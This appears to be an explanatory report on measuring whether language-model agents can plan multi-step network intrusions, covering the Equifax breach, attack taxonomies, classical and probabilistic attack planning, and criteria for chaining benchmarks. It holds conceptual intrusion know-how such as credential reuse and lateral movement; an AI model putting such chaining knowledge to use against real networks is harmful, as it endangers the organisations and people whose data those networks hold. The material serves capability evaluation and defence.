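# Measuring How Well Language Model Agents Plan Multi-Step Cyber Intrusions

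## What is a multi-step intrusion, and what does planning one involve?

A multi-step intrusion is a break-in to a computer network that takes several actions, each of which makes the next one possible. An intruder might get control of a public website, find a password stored on the machine that runs it, and use that password to open a database that outsiders can't reach directly. Security researchers call completing such a sequence "chaining".

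People carry out multi-step intrusions both as crime and as paid work. In a penetration test, an organisation hires specialists to attack its own systems so that it can fix the weaknesses they find before a criminal finds them. Researchers now put language models through similar exercises, because AI developers and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute want to know whether a model could let more people mount serious attacks, or let existing attackers work faster and at larger scale. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, lists both risks. A model that can do every step when given each one separately may still fail to find and finish the sequence unaided, so evaluators need to test the whole sequence as well as its parts.

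### Hosts, segments and ways in

A host is any computer on a network, such as a laptop, a web server or a machine that holds a database. Organisations usually divide their hosts into segments and restrict traffic between the segments. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) compares segments to a ship's watertight compartments, which keep one hole in the hull from sinking the ship.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures around it, that an attacker could use. An exploit is a program or technique for using it, and a patch is a fix that the software's maker releases. Credentials are what a person or program presents to prove its identity, most often a username and password. An intruder with valid credentials may not need an exploit, because the system is designed to let in whoever presents them.

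The foothold is the attacker's first point of control inside a network. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attacker behaviour, intruders can often enter and explore a network with ordinary rights but need higher ones to reach their goal. Privilege escalation means gaining more rights on a machine the attacker can already access. Lateral movement means using control of one machine to gain control of another. MITRE says this often involves exploring the network to find the target, then passing through several systems and accounts to reach it.

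### The Equifax breach

In 2017, intruders stole personal data on nearly half the US population from Equifax, one of the three big American credit reporting companies. The public record of how they did it is unusually full. The main account, *Data Protection* (2018), is a report to Congress by its audit office, the GAO, and relies largely on Equifax's own documents and officials.

On 8 March 2017 a US government response team publicised a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications. Equifax's security team forwarded the warning to more than 400 employees, and company policy required a patch within 48 hours. But the mailing list was out of date, so the warning didn't reach the people who looked after the online dispute portal, the website where consumers contest errors in their credit files. About a week later Equifax scanned its network for the flaw, but the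 scan also missed the portal.

Somebody scanning Equifax's systems had already found the vulnerable server on 10 March. They got in and confirmed that they could run commands, but took nothing. The theft began on 13 May, in what Equifax officials described as a separate incident. The attackers queried other databases from the portal and found a data store containing personal data and unencrypted usernames and passwords. They used these credentials to reach 48 databases unrelated to the portal, in addition to the three associated with it.

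The attackers ran about 9,000 queries, only some of which returned personal data, and extracted the results in small portions over encrypted connections that resembled normal web traffic. Equifax had a device for inspecting that traffic, but a digital certificate it needed had expired, so the data passed through unexamined. GAO puts the lapse at about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) puts it at nineteen months. Signs of the intrusion became visible after an administrator replaced the certificate in late July. The attack had lasted about 76 days. The count of affected Americans eventually reached 148 million, and the FTC (2019) announced a settlement of at least $575 million.

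The committee's staff called the breach "entirely preventable", which is true in the narrow sense that one patch would have blocked this way in. But the harm that each weakness could do depended on the others. A file of plain-text passwords is useless to an outsider who cannot reach it. On a properly segmented network, the unpatched portal would still have been a serious problem, but it would probably have exposed three databases instead of 51. Somebody grading these flaws one at a time could easily have rated each as moderate. In *Incalmo*, a study of language models attacking networks of many hosts, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that a test attack on the whole network might have shown Equifax how the unpatched software and the stored passwords combined.

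### Names for the stages

The best-known vocabulary for the stages of an attack comes from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin. It borrows the military term "kill chain" and divides an intrusion into seven ordered phases. Attackers research a target (reconnaissance), package an exploit with software for remote control (weaponization), get the package to the victim (delivery) and trigger the exploit (exploitation). They then set up lasting access (installation), open a channel back to their own machines (command and control) and pursue their original goal (actions on objectives).

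The scheme was meant to help defenders. An attacker following a given route has to get through every phase, so a single countermeasure in the right place defeats the attempt, and an attacker who reuses tools gives the defender more chances to place one. But if a network offers several routes to the same database, an attacker blocked on one may simply take another. A single chain cannot represent those alternatives. Attack graphs can, by mapping how an attacker's possible actions lead from one state of a network to another.

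MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, is much more detailed. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes tactics, the reasons for an attacker's actions, from techniques, the ways of achieving them. For instance, obtaining credentials is a tactic, and extracting them from a machine's memory is one way to do it. The October 2026 version, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026), lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for corporate networks. Older papers count 14 tactics, because MITRE split one in two in April 2026. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion may skip some.

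The main events at Equifax fit under both vocabularies roughly as follows, though some of the assignments are a matter of judgement.

| Event at Equifax | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for servers with the Struts flaw | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Breaking into the dispute portal | Exploitation | Initial Access |
| Hiding commands in existing encrypted channels | Command and control | Stealth |
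| Querying databases to learn what they held | Actions on objectives | Discovery |
| Reading the stored usernames and passwords | Actions on objectives | Credential Access |
| Entering 48 unrelated databases | Actions on objectives | Lateral Movement |
| Carrying the data out in small portions | Actions on objectives | Exfiltration |

Four of the seven events fall into the kill chain's last phase, including the step from three databases to 51. The kill chain therefore gives only a coarse picture of movement inside a network, where most of the chaining at Equifax took place. The table has no row for privilege escalation because GAO's account describes no such step, presumably because the passwords the attackers found already gave them the access they wanted.

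Evaluators use both vocabularies to find what their tests leave out. Rodriguez and colleagues examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks and sorted examples by phase. They concluded that existing evaluations gave much attention to exploiting vulnerabilities and too little to reconnaissance, evading detection and keeping access. But an evaluation can cover every stage without testing whether a model can connect them. The trial Rodriguez and colleagues ran gave a model 50 separate challenges, none of which depended on solving another.

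### Agents and where evaluators test them

In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model proposes a command, and other software runs it on a real or simulated machine and adds the output to the text the model reads before proposing the next command. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called the scaffold.

A test score depends on both the model and the scaffold, as Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*. Their best off-the-shelf agent, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 running in the company's Claude Code scaffold, often got as far as controlling the target machine with a normal user's rights. When they replaced either the model or the scaffold and kept the other, the resulting agent did not even confirm an exploitable weakness in the target on any task. Stronger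 models have since replaced these, but a low score may still reflect a poor scaffold more than the model's ability.

The other constraint is how much text a model may process. Models read and write in tokens, which are short fragments of words, and a token budget is the most text a model may read and write in one run. Network attacks can use up this budget quickly. In one run that Singer and colleagues examined, an agent issued 108 commands and accumulated 54,000 tokens of material. About a fifth of that came from a single command, which returned a huge list of file paths. The total is much larger if each rereading counts. If the material had grown evenly and the model had reread all of it before every command, it would have read nearly three million tokens. A budget that is ample for a short puzzle can therefore run out halfway through a long intrusion, however skilled the model is.

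The short puzzles are capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver proves success by finding a hidden string. Some, such as code-breaking puzzles, involve no break-in. Others need one action against one machine, and harder ones need a series of steps. Singer and colleagues found that the tasks in earlier studies of language models almost always stayed on a single host. A cyber range is a simulated network, with multiple hosts and often several segments, built for practising or testing attacks and defence. Evaluators use the term "full solve" for a run that reaches the range's final objective.

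### Planning, execution and perception

A run on a range can fail for different reasons, and the final score doesn't show which one. Wang and colleagues divide an automated attacker into three parts. The planner works out which actions are possible now and which is most worth trying. The executor turns that choice into exact commands and runs them. The perceptor turns the results, such as tool output or error messages, into a form the planner can use.

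Equifax's response to the Struts warning shows, from the defending side, how a sound plan can fail in execution. The company planned to patch within 48 hours and then scan to check. But the warning missed the people who needed it and, according to the FTC's complaint, the company had misconfigured the scanner. The scan then gave a false picture of the network, and the portal stayed open for months. A better plan would not have helped without a way to notice that the scan had failed.

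An agent may rightly decide to attack a certain server but get one detail of the exploit wrong. When the attempt fails, it may conclude that the server is secure and move on. Singer and colleagues point out that such an error also hides everything behind the server, so the agent plans its later steps from wrong information about the network. In the log, the resulting behavior can look like aimless wandering. To separate poor planning from poor execution, they wrote a reference solution for each test network and compared the logs against it. They first checked whether a task was relevant to the goal, and only then whether the agent had carried it out correctly.

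The three-way division is less clear in practice. In many agents, one model does all three jobs in a single stream of text, and some failures do not clearly belong to any one job. Wang and colleagues describe agents that saw a web address whose form hints at the software behind the site but did not follow up the hint as an experienced tester would. That could be poor reading or poor planning. Still, a test must try to separate the three jobs to distinguish a model that plans badly from one that plans well but mistypes.

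### Planning with an incomplete map

An intruder can rarely plan in the everyday sense of listing the steps beforehand. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025) formally describes the state of the network as its hosts, the services running on them and the attacker's current access. The attacker never sees the whole state. Each action returns an observation that reveals part of it, and a host's configuration stays unknown until a scan uncovers it.

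An intruder takes a first action, a₁, observes the result, o₁, then takes a second action, a₂, and so on. The intruder needs a rule, which researchers call a policy, that uses the whole history so far (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) to choose the next action, a₃, rather than a sequence of actions fixed in advance. Writing out every contingency beforehand is impractical even for small cases, because ten steps with three possible outcomes each produce 59,049 histories, and an outsider does not know what the outcomes could be.

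Earlier automated planners often ignored the attacker's uncertainty. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that attack-graph planning assumed full knowledge of the network, whereas a real attacker doesn't know the configuration or whether a given exploit will work. Planning languages such as PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language) describe each action by its preconditions and effects, which is awkward for a scan, whose effect is unknown until it finishes. Wang and colleagues therefore leave such effects blank. Their system runs the action, reads the result, fills in the effect and then recalculates which actions are possible.

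Human intruders are in the same position. The US indictment over the Equifax breach, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Military Personnel Charged with Computer Fraud, Economic Espionage and Wire Fraud*, alleges that the defendants spent several weeks running queries to learn how the company had structured its databases. No court has tested these allegations, but they fit GAO's figure of 9,000 queries, many of which found nothing useful.

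Attackers have to plan with information that may be wrong as well as incomplete. Tools give misleading output, and attackers act on assumptions that nothing has yet contradicted. Attempts also change the network: a failed attack can lock an account or crash a server, making earlier findings out of date. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that language models are well suited to these conditions because they can ignore stale parts of their notes, whereas a rule-based program needs explicit instructions to discard them. The proposed mechanism is plausible, but the logs of actual runs give it mixed support.

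One run by Singer and colleagues went as this argument would predict. They had a model direct an attack, through their own scaffold, on a test network modelled on Equifax, part of their MHBench collection. The model took control of one of two web servers but found no way further into the network from it. It then turned to the other server, found plain-text credentials there, and used them to reach the databases. A plan made at the start could not have identified the right server, so trying one was a reasonable way to find out.

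Other agents revised their plans too little or too much. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist stayed on unproductive routes, sometimes stalling on the same command for long periods. Claude Code was better at noticing and stopping stalled commands, but it gave up lines of attack it had barely begun. In some runs it downloaded a promising exploit and then, without trying it, started writing a new one for a different target.

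## How did researchers model intrusions before language models?

Researchers began generating attack plans by computer in the late 1990s. Most started with the easiest version of the problem, in which the planner knows the whole network and every action works as described. Later researchers dropped some of those assumptions, which made the plans more realistic but much harder to compute.

### Classical planning

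Classical planning, one of the oldest branches of AI, covers the easy version of the problem. *From Sands to Mansions* (2024), a paper on imitating cyberattacks automatically, defines a planning problem as (P, A, I, G). P is a set of facts, each true or false. A is a set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which make some facts true and may make others false.

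In symbols, an action a is possible in state s when pre(a) ⊆ s, meaning that s contains all of a's preconditions. It leads to a new state s′:

s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

To apply an action, the planner removes the facts that the action deletes, then adds the ones it makes true. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state I to a state containing every fact in the goal G. *Towards Automated Network Mitigation Analysis (extended)* (Speicher, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2019) describes the possible states as a directed graph, in which a plan is a path from the initial state to a goal state.

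PDDL is the standard language for describing such problems. As *CVE2AP* (2026) explains, a PDDL domain defines the actions in general terms, and a PDDL problem gives the initial state and goal of one scenario. A user can therefore write the action "log in from machine x to machine y with password z" once, and the planner fills in every combination of x, y and z.

### An example with three machines

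This example uses an invented network of three machines. A hosts a public website, B holds office files and C stores customer records. Outsiders can reach only A, A can connect to B, and B can connect to C. Password p opens B and password q opens C. The attacker wants the records, so the goal is has(records). At the start, the only true fact in the model is link(B, C), which means the connection between B and C is working.

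| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Break into A | none | control(A) |
| Read a file on A | control(A) | knows(p) |
| Log in to B | control(A), knows(p) | control(B) |
| Use a flaw in B | control(A) | control(B) |
| Gain administrator rights on B | control(B) | admin(B) |
| Read a protected file on B | admin(B) | knows(q) |
| Log in to C | control(B), knows(q), link(B, C) | control(C) |
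| Copy the records | control(C) | has(records) |

The shortest plan has six actions. The attacker breaks into A, uses the flaw in B, gains administrator rights there, reads the protected file, logs in to C and copies the records. Another plan has seven actions, because the attacker reads the file on A and logs in to B with the password instead of using the flaw.

Logging in to C requires both control of B and knowledge of the password q. A map of which machines can connect would show a link from B to C from the beginning, but the attacker can't use it until two more actions on B have produced the password.

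Seven facts can change in this example, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. The preconditions rule out all but 13 of them (for example, the attacker can't know q without first controlling A). Nearly half of the 13 exist because reading the file on A is optional, so every situation after the attacker controls A comes in two versions, with and without the password p. Each further optional gain of this kind would roughly double the number.

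### Attack graphs

The attack graph came from Sandia National Laboratories in the US. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed a tool that finds the attack paths most likely to succeed or requiring the least effort from the attacker. *A graph-based network-vulnerability analysis system* (Swiler) lists the inputs such a tool needs: a database of common attacks broken into atomic steps, the layout and configuration of the network, and a profile of the attacker. The software matches these against each other and produces a graph whose nodes are stages of an attack.

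If each arrow in the graph has a probability of success, finding the attack most likely to succeed is a route-finding problem. Three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 all succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36. Replacing each probability p with a distance of −log p turns that product into a sum, so an ordinary shortest-route algorithm will find the path with the highest product. The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, which is often false.

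Phillips and Swiler gave little detail about how to generate the graphs, and for some years security teams drew them by hand. In *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, Sheyner, Haines and colleagues (2002) considered this impractical for graphs of more than about a hundred nodes. They used model checking, which tests whether a system can ever violate a stated rule. If the rule is that no intruder ever reaches the records, every violation the software finds is an attack. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing (2002) therefore define an attack graph as a compact representation of all the paths that end with the intruder's success.

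A defender can also use a complete graph to work out which fixes would be enough to stop every attack. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* shows that choosing the smallest sufficient set of security measures is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the smallest collection that includes at least one item from every set in a list. Here each set represents an attack, and its items are the measures that would stop that attack. In the three-machine example, repairing the flaw in B stops the six-step attack but not the seven-step one, while denying administrator rights on B stops both.

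The problem with complete graphs is their size. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that most algorithms published by then had produced graphs only for networks of fewer than 20 hosts.

### Assuming that attackers never lose anything

One way to shrink the problem is to assume that attackers never lose what they gain, such as control of a machine or knowledge of a password. Researchers call this assumption monotonicity. In 2002, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik used it in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* to avoid listing every state.

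Ten facts that can each be true or false allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. In general, a planner has to track these states separately, because an action that helps in one may destroy something the attacker needs in another. But if the attacker never loses a fact, and no action requires a fact to be false, then gaining a fact never rules out an action. The planner can therefore keep a single list of the facts the attacker could obtain. It adds the effects of every action that the list makes possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. Each round adds at least one fact, so ten facts take at most ten rounds. In the three-machine example, control(A) appears in round one, knows(p) and control(B) in round two, and has(records) in round six.

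This procedure quickly answers whether the goal is reachable at all. Finding the shortest plan can still be hard when actions have several preconditions.

The assumption became popular. Hoffmann's survey *Simulated Penetration Testing* (2015) lists several groups that adopted it, including Ou, Boyer and McQueen in 2006. Their work built on MulVAL, a tool by Ou and others that derives possible attacks from logical rules. *Automated Penetration Testing* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2024) describes a much later system that used MulVAL to lay out the possible attacks on a network and then trained a machine-learning program to choose among them.

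Hoffmann considers the assumption reasonable for access rights and passwords, because attackers usually keep these unless the defender detects them and the attack ends. Speicher and colleagues are more cautious, because an exploit may crash the machine it targets. In their example, an attack succeeds 50% of the time, does nothing 49% of the time and makes the target unavailable 1% of the time.

If using the flaw in B in the three-machine example also permanently broke link(B, C), the six-step plan would fail when the attacker tried to log in to C, and only the seven-step plan would work. A planner that ignores losses would still report six steps. Its plan would be invalid, but six would still be a correct lower limit, because ignoring losses can only make a problem easier. General-purpose planners make use of this easier problem. Metric-FF, the planner used in much of the work on attack planning,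 solves a version without losses to estimate how far each state is from the goal, then uses the estimates to guide its search through the real problem.

### Planners instead of complete graphs

A planner can find one path through an attack graph without building the whole graph. Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) introduced this approach to the AI planning community in *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*. They modelled an office in which a malicious employee, Bob, wants to read a secret document. Their PDDL model, with 124 kinds of fact and 56 actions, included only four computers but also covered rooms, door keys, email and which colleagues trusted each other.

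In the first plan, Bob captured an administrator's password as it crossed the network and used it to give himself permission to read the document. The researchers then changed the model to block that attack and ran the planner again. In the new plan, Bob walked into a colleague's office and read the document over the colleague's shoulder. The researchers blocked seven attacks before the planner could find no more. When they made the administrator a conspirator, it found two more. The nine plans had between 18 and 44 steps, and the planner found each one in five seconds or less.

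Boddy and colleagues contrast this with Sheyner's earlier work, in which a model checker took two hours to build the graph for two servers, a firewall and eight exploits. They say they did not run a direct comparison. The programs' tasks also differed, because the model checker searched for every attack and the planner for only one. Still, one attack at a time was enough for Boddy's cycle of finding an attack, blocking it and searching again.

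The planner also scaled poorly because it worked with every concrete version of each action. An action with nine blanks and three candidates for each blank has 3⁹ = 19,683 versions. Boddy and colleagues split such actions into smaller ones. In their example, an action with nine blanks became two actions, one with five blanks and one with six, which would reduce the total to 3⁵ + 3⁶ = 972. Even so, when they enlarged the model from 83 objects to 231, the number of concrete actions rose from about 7,400 to 200,000. The planner's running time rose from under a second to more than two and a half minutes, mostly because the computer ran out of memory. Experts who reviewed the model thought a real-world version would have to be about ten times larger.

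### The Core Security model

In *Attack Planning in the Real World*, Lucangeli Obes, Sarraute and Richarte (2013) connected a planner to Core Security's working penetration-testing tool. They first presented the work in 2010, and according to Hoffmann, Core Security has used the approach commercially since that year. Their program translated each exploit's requirements and the tool's information about the target network into PDDL. The planner returned a sequence of actions, and the tool carried them out.

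The tool had about 300 exploits that worked across a network. Each needed a separate action for every operating system it could attack, so the PDDL domain held up to 1,800 actions. The planner could still handle much bigger networks than earlier attack-graph programs. It took 25 seconds to plan an attack in a simulated network of 480 machines. In a network of 120 machines, the researchers moved the target deeper and deeper until reaching it took twenty lateral movements and more than sixty steps. Memory use stayed constant and the running time grew slowly. In a third test, the faster planner took less than six seconds to plan the takeover of 100 machines out of 200.

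These results depend heavily on how the model represents an attack, so they don't show that long chains are easy to plan in general. Hoffmann points out that, in a slightly simplified version of the model, every exploit needs control of one machine and gives control of another. With a single target, finding the best plan is then the same as finding the shortest route on a map, which computers have done efficiently since the 1950s. Even a twenty-machine chain is therefore easy to plan in this version. It has no step like logging in to C, where the attacker has to combine control of one machine with a password found by other means.

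The length of a plan is also a misleading measure of how hard the attack is. One sample plan from Lucangeli Obes and colleagues has 19 steps, but only five are exploits. The others establish that two machines can communicate or record that a machine is now under control. Boddy's plans also include minor steps. The first three in one plan are the administrator sitting down at a computer, typing a user name and typing a password. Splitting an action to save memory also makes a plan longer without making the attack harder.

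### Planning under uncertainty

To give its planner a description of the network, Core Security's product scanned extensively and chose the most plausible configuration for each machine. The scanning took time and generated traffic, and its results could still be wrong.

*An Algorithm to Find Optimal Attack Paths in Nondeterministic Scenarios* (Sarraute, Richarte and Lucángeli Obes, 2013) took an intermediate approach, attaching a probability of success to each exploit. This turns the problem into a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of choices whose results are partly random. Hoffmann points out that a simple MDP treats repeated attempts at the same exploit as independent. If an exploit works on 30% of machines that look like the target, the model gives at least one of ten attempts a 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, chance of succeeding. In reality the target usually either has the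 weakness or lacks it, so repeating the same attempt achieves nothing. Hoffmann's remedy is to allow each exploit only once per target.

That still leaves out what a failure reveals about other exploits. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann (2013), in *Penetration Testing == POMDP Solving?*, proposed to represent the attacker's ignorance directly, using a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The attacker holds a belief b, which gives a probability for every possible state of the network. After taking action a and observing o, the attacker updates the belief:

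b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

T is the probability that the action leads from state s to state s′, and O is the probability of the observation if s′ is the true state. In this model, the target's configuration fully determines what each action does, so updating the belief mostly means eliminating the configurations that contradict the observation and rescaling the probabilities of the rest.

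*POMDPs Make Better Hackers* (Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann, 2012), a fuller version of the work, includes an example with two exploits that target different programs, both of which the same protective setting defeats. Controlling the machine is worth 100 points, and each action subtracts 10. Initially, once a scan has found one of the programs, the exploit for the other has about a 20% chance of working, for an expected gain of 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 points. But if the attacker tries the first program's exploit and it fails, the protective setting is probably on. The remaining exploit's chance then drops to about 5%, for an expected gain of 0.05 × 100 − 10 = −5 points, so the attacker does better to give up on that machine. A classical plan cannot include this reasoning because it does not allow for failed actions.

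The drawback is the number of states. Two programs and one protective setting gave a single machine 18 possible configurations, so ten such machines would have 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion. The researchers therefore solved POMDPs only for individual machines, then combined the results for each subnetwork and finally for the whole network. With roughly 100 machines and 100 exploits, this took less than 37 seconds.

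They could measure how much the shortcut reduced attack quality only on networks of up to six machines, where an exact solution was feasible. The loss averaged 1.96%, with a worst case of 14.1%. It grew with the size of the network, averaging 4.37% at six machines, so the loss at 100 machines is unknown. They also did not test whether the method beat Core's existing practice of scanning everything and then running a classical planner.

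MITRE's Caldera, an automated attack system that researchers later tried against networks of many hosts, drew on several of these traditions. According to *HARMer* (Enoch, Huang and colleagues, 2020), Caldera's planning work used classical planning, MDPs and Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates how good a choice is by randomly simulating what could follow it many times.

### Where the models fell short

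Even the POMDP work assumed that the attacker knew which subnetworks existed and what each firewall blocked. This assumption is reasonable for a company testing its own network, but not for an outsider. Hoffmann recommends keeping it anyway, because reasoning about every possible layout would be too complex.

Somebody also has to write the actions, and they interact. Boddy and colleagues give the example of an attacker recovering secrets from the part of a disk where a computer temporarily stores memory contents. Adding that action is simple, but the modeller then has to revisit every existing action that might leave a secret there. A planner can combine the actions in its model in ways nobody expected, as Bob's successive attacks showed, but it can't invent a missing action. *From Sands to Mansions* criticises much of the earlier work for using action sets too abstract or too limited to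 reflect real attacks. Researchers have since used language models to write PDDL descriptions, as in *CVE2AP*, and to work alongside a planner during an attack, as in the system by Wang and colleagues.

The probabilities are the weakest part. Sarraute, Buffet and Hoffmann generated their initial beliefs from a simple model of how often users update software, which they themselves called unrealistic. Three years later, Hoffmann wrote that the question of where to get these numbers was still wide open. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* avoided the question by having a program learn from trial and error in a simulator, without stated probabilities. The program found the best attack paths in a range of small networks, but the method was not practical for large ones. Most of this research stayed in simulators, and Skandylas and Asplund found few demonstrations that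 such plans transfer to real penetration tests.

### What a test designer can use

The designer of a cyber range chose the machines, planted the weaknesses and knows every password. Classical planning assumes this full knowledge of the network, which makes it a poor imitation of an intruder, but the assumption holds for the designer. Probabilities also matter less, because the designer can check whether each planted weakness works.

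The most direct benefit of a planner is that it can confirm the range has a solution and find the shortest one in the model, which serves as a reference path. It may also find a shortcut the designer did not intend. In the three-machine example, a designer who wanted to test whether agents reuse stolen passwords would learn that the flaw in B lets agents skip the password on A.

The designer can also use the same model to count necessary steps. In planning research, a "landmark" is something every successful plan must include. To test whether an action is a landmark, the designer deletes it from the model and checks whether the goal is still reachable. The three-machine example has five such actions, and every plan must also either log in to B or use its flaw, which makes six landmarks. Reading the file on A is not a landmark, so a fair score wouldn't penalise an agent for leaving it out.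 But if using the flaw breaks the link to C, reading that file and logging in with the password both become necessary, and the count rises to seven, though a planner that ignores losses would still count six.

Finally, a designer can check an agent's plan without running it. The checker starts from the initial state and, for each action in turn, confirms that the preconditions hold and applies the effects. Given the six-step plan in the version with the fragile link, it would stop at the login to C and report that link(B, C) is false. This check helps to separate planning from execution. If the plan passes but the agent fails on the range, either the agent carried out a step badly or the model does not match the range.

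This kind of check depends on how complete the model is. An agent may find a route that the designer never wrote down, and the checker would reject it even though it works. Step counts also depend on the designer's choices. One designer might treat a login as a single step and another as three, so a count of 20 on one range and 40 on another is weak evidence of which is harder unless both designers used the same unit.

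## What makes a test measure chaining rather than single-step skill?

A test measures chaining only if an agent that has every necessary skill can still fail, for instance because it overlooks a password it will need later or abandons the right route too early. A reviewer with access to the test can check whether its design allows such failures. The 50 challenges that Rodriguez and colleagues used make a long test, but they don't measure chaining because they are unconnected.

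### Criteria for a chaining test

To measure chaining, a test must make later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. In the three-machine example, the login to C depends on a password found on B. To check this, a designer can start an agent at a later step without the earlier results. If the agent still succeeds, perhaps because the password is easy to guess, that part of the test doesn't measure chaining.

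The attack should also cross several machines and at least one boundary between network segments. Steps on a single machine can depend on each other, but the agent doesn't have to find its next target. On a segmented network, it must work out which machines it can reach from where and track which credentials give access to what.

To measure chaining, a test must not give the agent the list of steps. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) describes attacks on a segmented network of several hosts, but its agents follow a fixed workflow, from exploring the network to removing their traces. This tests their ability to carry out a plan much more than their ability to find one. A published solution can also reveal the steps if it was in the model's training data.

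The network needs false trails, meaning actions that look worthwhile but don't lead to the goal. Without them, an agent can finish by trying whatever is available. Even with them, trial and error may be enough if wrong choices fail at once. Suppose an agent faces five equally plausible actions at each of ten steps. Trying them in random order takes three attempts per step on average, or 30 in all, which fits within a generous token budget. False trails are much harder to get past by guessing when the agent discovers its mistakes late. If it has to choose correctly three times in a row before it gets any feedback, there are 5³ = 125 combinations to try, compared with at most 15 actions when it gets feedback after each choice.

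Agents can also be misled when there are no deliberate decoys. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source attack systems on the same challenges. Eight of the systems reported a false flag at least once, in some cases because they mistook an ordinary encoded string for the real one.

Evaluators also need to measure how hard each step is by itself, because a failed run may only mean that one step was too hard. They can do this by starting the agent at each step in turn, with the access and credentials it would have gained by then. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that a benchmark called PACEbench added networks of several hosts, as well as web application firewalls, which filter out suspicious requests. Every agent scored zero on the tasks that required getting past a firewall. These scores can't distinguish a good planner from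 a bad one, because the same obstacle stops both.

### The independence baseline

With single-step success rates, evaluators can calculate how often an agent should finish if chaining adds no difficulty of its own. Suppose a chain has n steps, and sᵢ is the agent's success rate on step i when it starts with everything it needs. If the steps succeed or fail independently and the agent gets one try at each, its chance of finishing is

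P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Small error rates compound over a long chain. Over 32 steps, a success rate of 99% per step gives a 72% chance of finishing, 97% gives 38%, and 90% gives 3%. An agent can therefore look competent on every step and still almost never finish, even if its planning is sound.

Recovery makes just as large a difference. If the agent gets a second, independent try at each step with a 90% success rate, it fails the step only when both tries fail, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. This raises the success rate per step to 99% and the chance of finishing from 3% to 72%. Repeating the same attempt usually isn't enough, because the two tries wouldn't be independent. The agent has to recognise why it failed and try something else, which is part of planning.

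The agent's chance of finishing one route is the product of its success rates on each step, counting only runs that reached that step unaided. These rates may be lower than the isolated ones, because the agent arrives with a cluttered record of earlier output or a mistaken idea of the network. They may also be higher, because it has learned something useful on the way. Suppose an agent completes each of ten steps 95% of the time in isolation, which multiplies out to a baseline of 60%, but finishes only 20% of full runs. Its average success rate per step within the chain is then about 85% (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), ten percentage points lower than in isolation. A result above the baseline would suggest that the agent recovers from failures or finds other routes.

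### How existing tests compare

Most tests meet some of the criteria. The table sorts the main kinds, along with CyScenarioBench, a set of attack scenarios whose design the security company Irregular describes in *CyScenarioBench*. The entries are rough because tests of the same kind differ.

| Kind of test | Dependent steps | Several machines | Step list withheld | False trails | Single-step difficulty known |
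|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag sets | Sometimes | Rarely | Usually | Sometimes | Often, as many tasks are one step |
| Exploit-development ladders | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Single-host tests | Usually | No | Usually | Often | Rarely |
| Multi-host tests | Usually | Yes | Varies | Varies | Rarely |
| CyScenarioBench | Yes | Yes | Apparently | Yes | Partly |

The best-known capture-the-flag set is Cybench, with 40 tasks from four competitions. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* traces the top score from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025. A web page titled *Cybench*, which reproduces Anthropic's figures, lists 100% on a 35-task subset for two later Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. Once models reach a test's maximum score, it can't measure further progress, which complicates comparisons with harder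 tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reported "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag tasks but "significant improvement" on multi-step simulations. That could mean chaining improved faster than single-step skill, or only that the simulations had more room for improvement.

Some capture-the-flag tasks involve chaining. Peng and colleagues examined runs that required combining several vulnerabilities, and only 16.67% completed the chain. In the rest, the systems either missed a vulnerability or failed to combine the ones they had found. Nearly all of these systems used DeepSeek-Chat-v3.2, and much stronger models now exist.

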